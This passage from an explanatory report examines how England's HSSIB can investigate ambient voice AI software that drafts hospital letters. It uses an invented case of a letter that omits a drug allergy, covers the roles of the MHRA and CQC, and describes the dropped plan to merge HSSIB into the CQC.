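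Ambient voice software raises similar problems. In many hospitals, the same small teams probably look after both kinds of software, so the new investigation is unlikely to find them well equipped for AI. But an ePMA system mostly follows fixed rules, while ambient voice software generates new text each time, so HSSIB can apply its earlier findings on oversight more safely than its findings on how the software fails.

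Another investigation examined electronic discharge summaries, which tell GPs and community services what happened to a patient in hospital. Clinical Services Journal's *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail* reports that HSSIB found that important information about diagnoses, medicines and follow-up was often late, incomplete or missing, and that patients had been harmed. Ambient voice software might reduce this old problem of omissions in letters, since it doesn't rely on a doctor remembering the start of a consultation after a hectic end. It might also replace familiar omissions with ones that doctors don't expect.

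An investigation like HSSIB's can explain how omissions reach patients, but is unlikely to show whether software makes them more or less common. Suppose doctors omit a serious allergy from 2 in every 1,000 letters and the software omits one from 1 in 1,000. Researchers would need to check roughly 23,500 letters of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Hospitals and suppliers could do this by comparing letters with recordings, but a few investigators interviewing staff could not.

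### An example: a letter that omits a drug allergy

The following case is invented. A woman in hospital with pneumonia develops a severe rash after her first dose of penicillin, and the ward changes her antibiotic. At a follow-up appointment six weeks later, she and the consultant discuss the reaction for about 20 seconds. Ambient voice software drafts a letter to her GP that covers her breathing, X-ray and plan to return to work but omits the reaction. The consultant reads it, finds every sentence correct, and signs. In the winter the GP prescribes amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a chest infection. She collapses at home and survives after emergency treatment.

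An omission like this is harder to catch than an invented fact, which may strike the consultant as odd when it appears on the screen. To notice an omission, the consultant has to remember what the patient said and compare it with the draft.

| Who | What they would ask | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer | Did the software fail to hear the allergy, or did it hear it and leave it out of the summary? Have other customers had the same problem? | Change the model or the template, and warn other hospitals |
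| The hospital | Why did the consultant not notice? Was the reaction in the patient's record? Which other letters might be wrong? | Check past letters, change how the clinic works, or stop using the software |
| The MHRA | Is the software a medical device? If so, are its risks still acceptable, and did the manufacturer meet its duties? | Require corrections or restrict the product, if it is a device |
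| HSSIB | Why could this happen in many hospitals? Which safeguards does each organisation assume that another provides? | Recommend changes to national bodies |

The manufacturer may find the error hard to reproduce when it investigates, because many generative models can produce different letters from the same recording. If this model omits the allergy once in every 20 attempts, a single rerun has a 95% chance of producing a correct letter, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the software is sound. The engineer would need about 60 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the omission again. The test also needs the original recording, software version and settings, any of which may be gone by the winter.

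The hospital has to investigate first, whatever HSSIB does. Benneyworth told MPs that HSSIB does not replace local investigations, which she said vary in quality. HSSIB tries to improve them by training NHS staff, and about 40,000 people have enrolled in its free courses over three years. A hospital team might find that ward staff recorded the reaction in the notes but never entered it in the allergy field, so the letter was the GP's only chance to learn of it. The team could correct that in its own hospital within days.

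The MHRA's inquiry may end with the answer to the first question, because its powers over devices do not cover software that only drafts letters for review. HSSIB can examine the ward, the letter, the software and the GP practice, because its remit is the safety of care, whatever a product's legal category.

HSSIB would probably treat this letter as evidence about a wider pattern rather than investigate it alone, and might visit several hospitals that use different suppliers. It might find that the suppliers expect consultants to catch omissions, consultants assume the software includes anything as serious as an allergy, and GPs take a hospital letter with no allergy section to mean no new allergy. Each assumption is understandable, but together they leave no one checking. HSSIB could then recommend a national standard requiring every letter to state the patient's allergies or that nobody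 asked about them. This would also protect patients whose letters are typed by hand.

If the patient claimed compensation, a court would ask whether the consultant or someone else had fallen below a reasonable standard of care, and whether that caused her collapse. It might decide that the consultant had. HSSIB could accept that the consultant made a mistake and still recommend the new standard, because other consultants are likely to make the same mistake.

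### What role HSSIB and others see for it

HSSIB says it can help support the safe adoption of AI technologies by improving understanding of their opportunities and risks. The word "support" implies that HSSIB expects hospitals to adopt AI and wants to help them do so safely. Benneyworth did not suggest that hospitals should wait for HSSIB's findings before adopting it.

Patient Safety Learning has described a role for HSSIB in patient safety generally, without singling out AI. In *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (July 2025), the charity called HSSIB's staff expert investigators and praised their education programmes. It also complained that organisations tend not to share what they learn from incidents and investigations. National investigations can help with that because HSSIB makes its reports public. Flashman's opening summary includes no role for HSSIB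 in regulating AI.

Benneyworth's statement doesn't mention any task the Commission has given HSSIB. The most obvious place for the government to assign one is the roadmap due by spring 2027. A sensible task would be to examine a few serious incidents involving AI each year and report what they have in common. HSSIB could do this under its current powers but would need staff for it.

HSSIB's report is due in the summer, after the roadmap, so its findings will probably come too late to influence the first allocation of duties. They may be in time for the 2027 consultation on which AI products count as medical devices. If HSSIB finds that letter-drafting software can contribute to serious harm, the MHRA will have a stronger reason to reconsider excluding such products from the definition.

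### How much HSSIB can do

HSSIB is small. In a recent year, it published 16 investigation reports containing 20 recommendations, and launched 16 new investigations. Any investigation of AI takes up capacity that HSSIB could use for other problems in healthcare. Benneyworth counted 39 recommendations in HSSIB's first three years, fewer than the Commission made in a single report. In July, the shadow health minister Caroline Johnson relayed a higher count of 56. HSSIB regards the low number as a strength, because national bodies are more likely to act on a few well-supported recommendations than on hundreds. But it can't investigate every new type of AI tool, so hospitals will have to learn about most of them without its help.

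Its investigations are also slow by the standards of software. The ambient voice investigation will take about a year from launch to report, and suppliers may release several new versions in that time. Details about how a screen looks could be out of date by publication, but findings about who checks letters, or why staff don't report errors, should last much longer. HSSIB would therefore do better to concentrate on findings of that kind and leave particular faults to the manufacturers and the MHRA.

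HSSIB's remit covers England only. Its investigators can't enter a hospital in Cardiff, even if it uses the same software as one in Leeds and has had the same accident. But the MHRA regulates devices across the UK, so a change it makes on HSSIB's advice could also protect patients in Wales, Scotland and Northern Ireland, whereas a change by NHS England would not.

HSSIB may find it harder to get manufacturers' data in practice than the law suggests. It can demand information from any person, including companies, and its *Information for NHS and healthcare staff* says that investigators may speak to manufacturers and that the information they share is protected. A supplier might therefore be more open with HSSIB than with a customer who could sue. But if the developer is abroad and has no office in England, investigators can't enter its premises and take its records, and a notice demanding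 them would probably be hard to enforce. Even if a manufacturer complied fully, HSSIB would need people who can interpret the test results and version histories it sent.

Confidentiality also limits what HSSIB can tell hospitals. Suppose a supplier's engineer tells HSSIB, under protection, that the company has known for months that its model omits patients' allergies. HSSIB may be able to alert a regulator under one of the exceptions, but it can't routinely pass on what witnesses say, because fewer of them would then speak. It can describe the risk in its report without naming the company, but a hospital that uses the product would then learn only that such faults exist, not that its own supplier's model has one.

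### The Dash review and HSSIB's future

HSSIB's future as a separate body was also uncertain for more than a year. Penny Dash reviewed England's patient safety organisations for the government and reported in July 2025. She recommended that HSSIB continue as a centre of excellence for investigations, but as a distinct unit inside the CQC. The government accepted this and included the transfer in its Health Bill.

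The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) fact sheet argued in May 2026 that a merger would reduce duplication, clarify who does what, and give recommendations more prominence because they would come from the regulator that every provider already listens to. Smyth told MPs that patients and service users could give feedback through more than 70 kinds of channel or organisation, and that HSSIB's isolation had made it less effective. The prominence argument has some force because HSSIB can't make anyone follow its advice. It is weaker for HSSIB's own recommendations, which go to national bodies rather than the providers the CQC inspects.

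Opponents of the merger were mainly worried about independence. Benneyworth said it would be very difficult for a directorate of the CQC to comment on how the CQC was managing safety. The ePMA investigation shows that this was a real problem, because one of its recommendations was about the CQC's own oversight of digital safety standards. If the ambient voice investigation reached a similar conclusion after a merger, HSSIB's investigators would have to criticise their employer.

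Confidentiality was the other difficulty. The bill contained safeguards, but Benneyworth thought its wording could give anyone working at the CQC access to protected material. Even if the law prevented this, staff might see HSSIB as part of the regulator and say less. Healthcare Management's *CQC warns HSSIB merger risks 'conflict of interest'* quotes a letter in which the CQC warned that one part of the merged organisation could hold information about a risk to patients that the other part could not act on. The CQC had not yet found a practical way to resolve the conflict completely.

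The government dropped the planned transfer in October 2026. On 22 October, the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to say that its latest proposals preserve HSSIB's current status in legislation. The bill was still before the House of Lords on 26 October, the date of the Health Foundation's *Briefing* (2026) for the committee stage. HSSIB remains a separate public body under the 2022 Act, and will keep that status if Parliament passes the bill with the government's changes or if the bill fails.

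Patient Safety Learning responded cautiously to the transfer in July 2025. It welcomed the decision to keep HSSIB's investigators but asked how the CQC would protect their independence. It also wanted patients, carers and staff to remain able to suggest subjects for investigation. The charity objected more strongly to another of Dash's proposals, that the MHRA host the Patient Safety Commissioner. It had "significant reservations" about the effect on the role's credibility and independence.

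The Patient Safety Management Network, a voluntary group that meets through the charity's hub, was more critical of the HSSIB plan. Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026) reports that its members feared conflicts of interest and doubted that staff would continue to trust the protections for what they say. These concerns are not the charity's formal position, but they deserve attention because the network has over 2,000 members from more than 650 organisations, many of whom would have to persuade their own colleagues to speak to investigators.

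The decision matters to the ambient voice investigation because much of its evidence will have to come from people who volunteer it. A consultant who has stopped reading drafted letters properly can now tell HSSIB without wondering whether the hospital's inspector will find out. HSSIB can also direct its recommendations at the CQC, the MHRA or the department if it finds the problem there.
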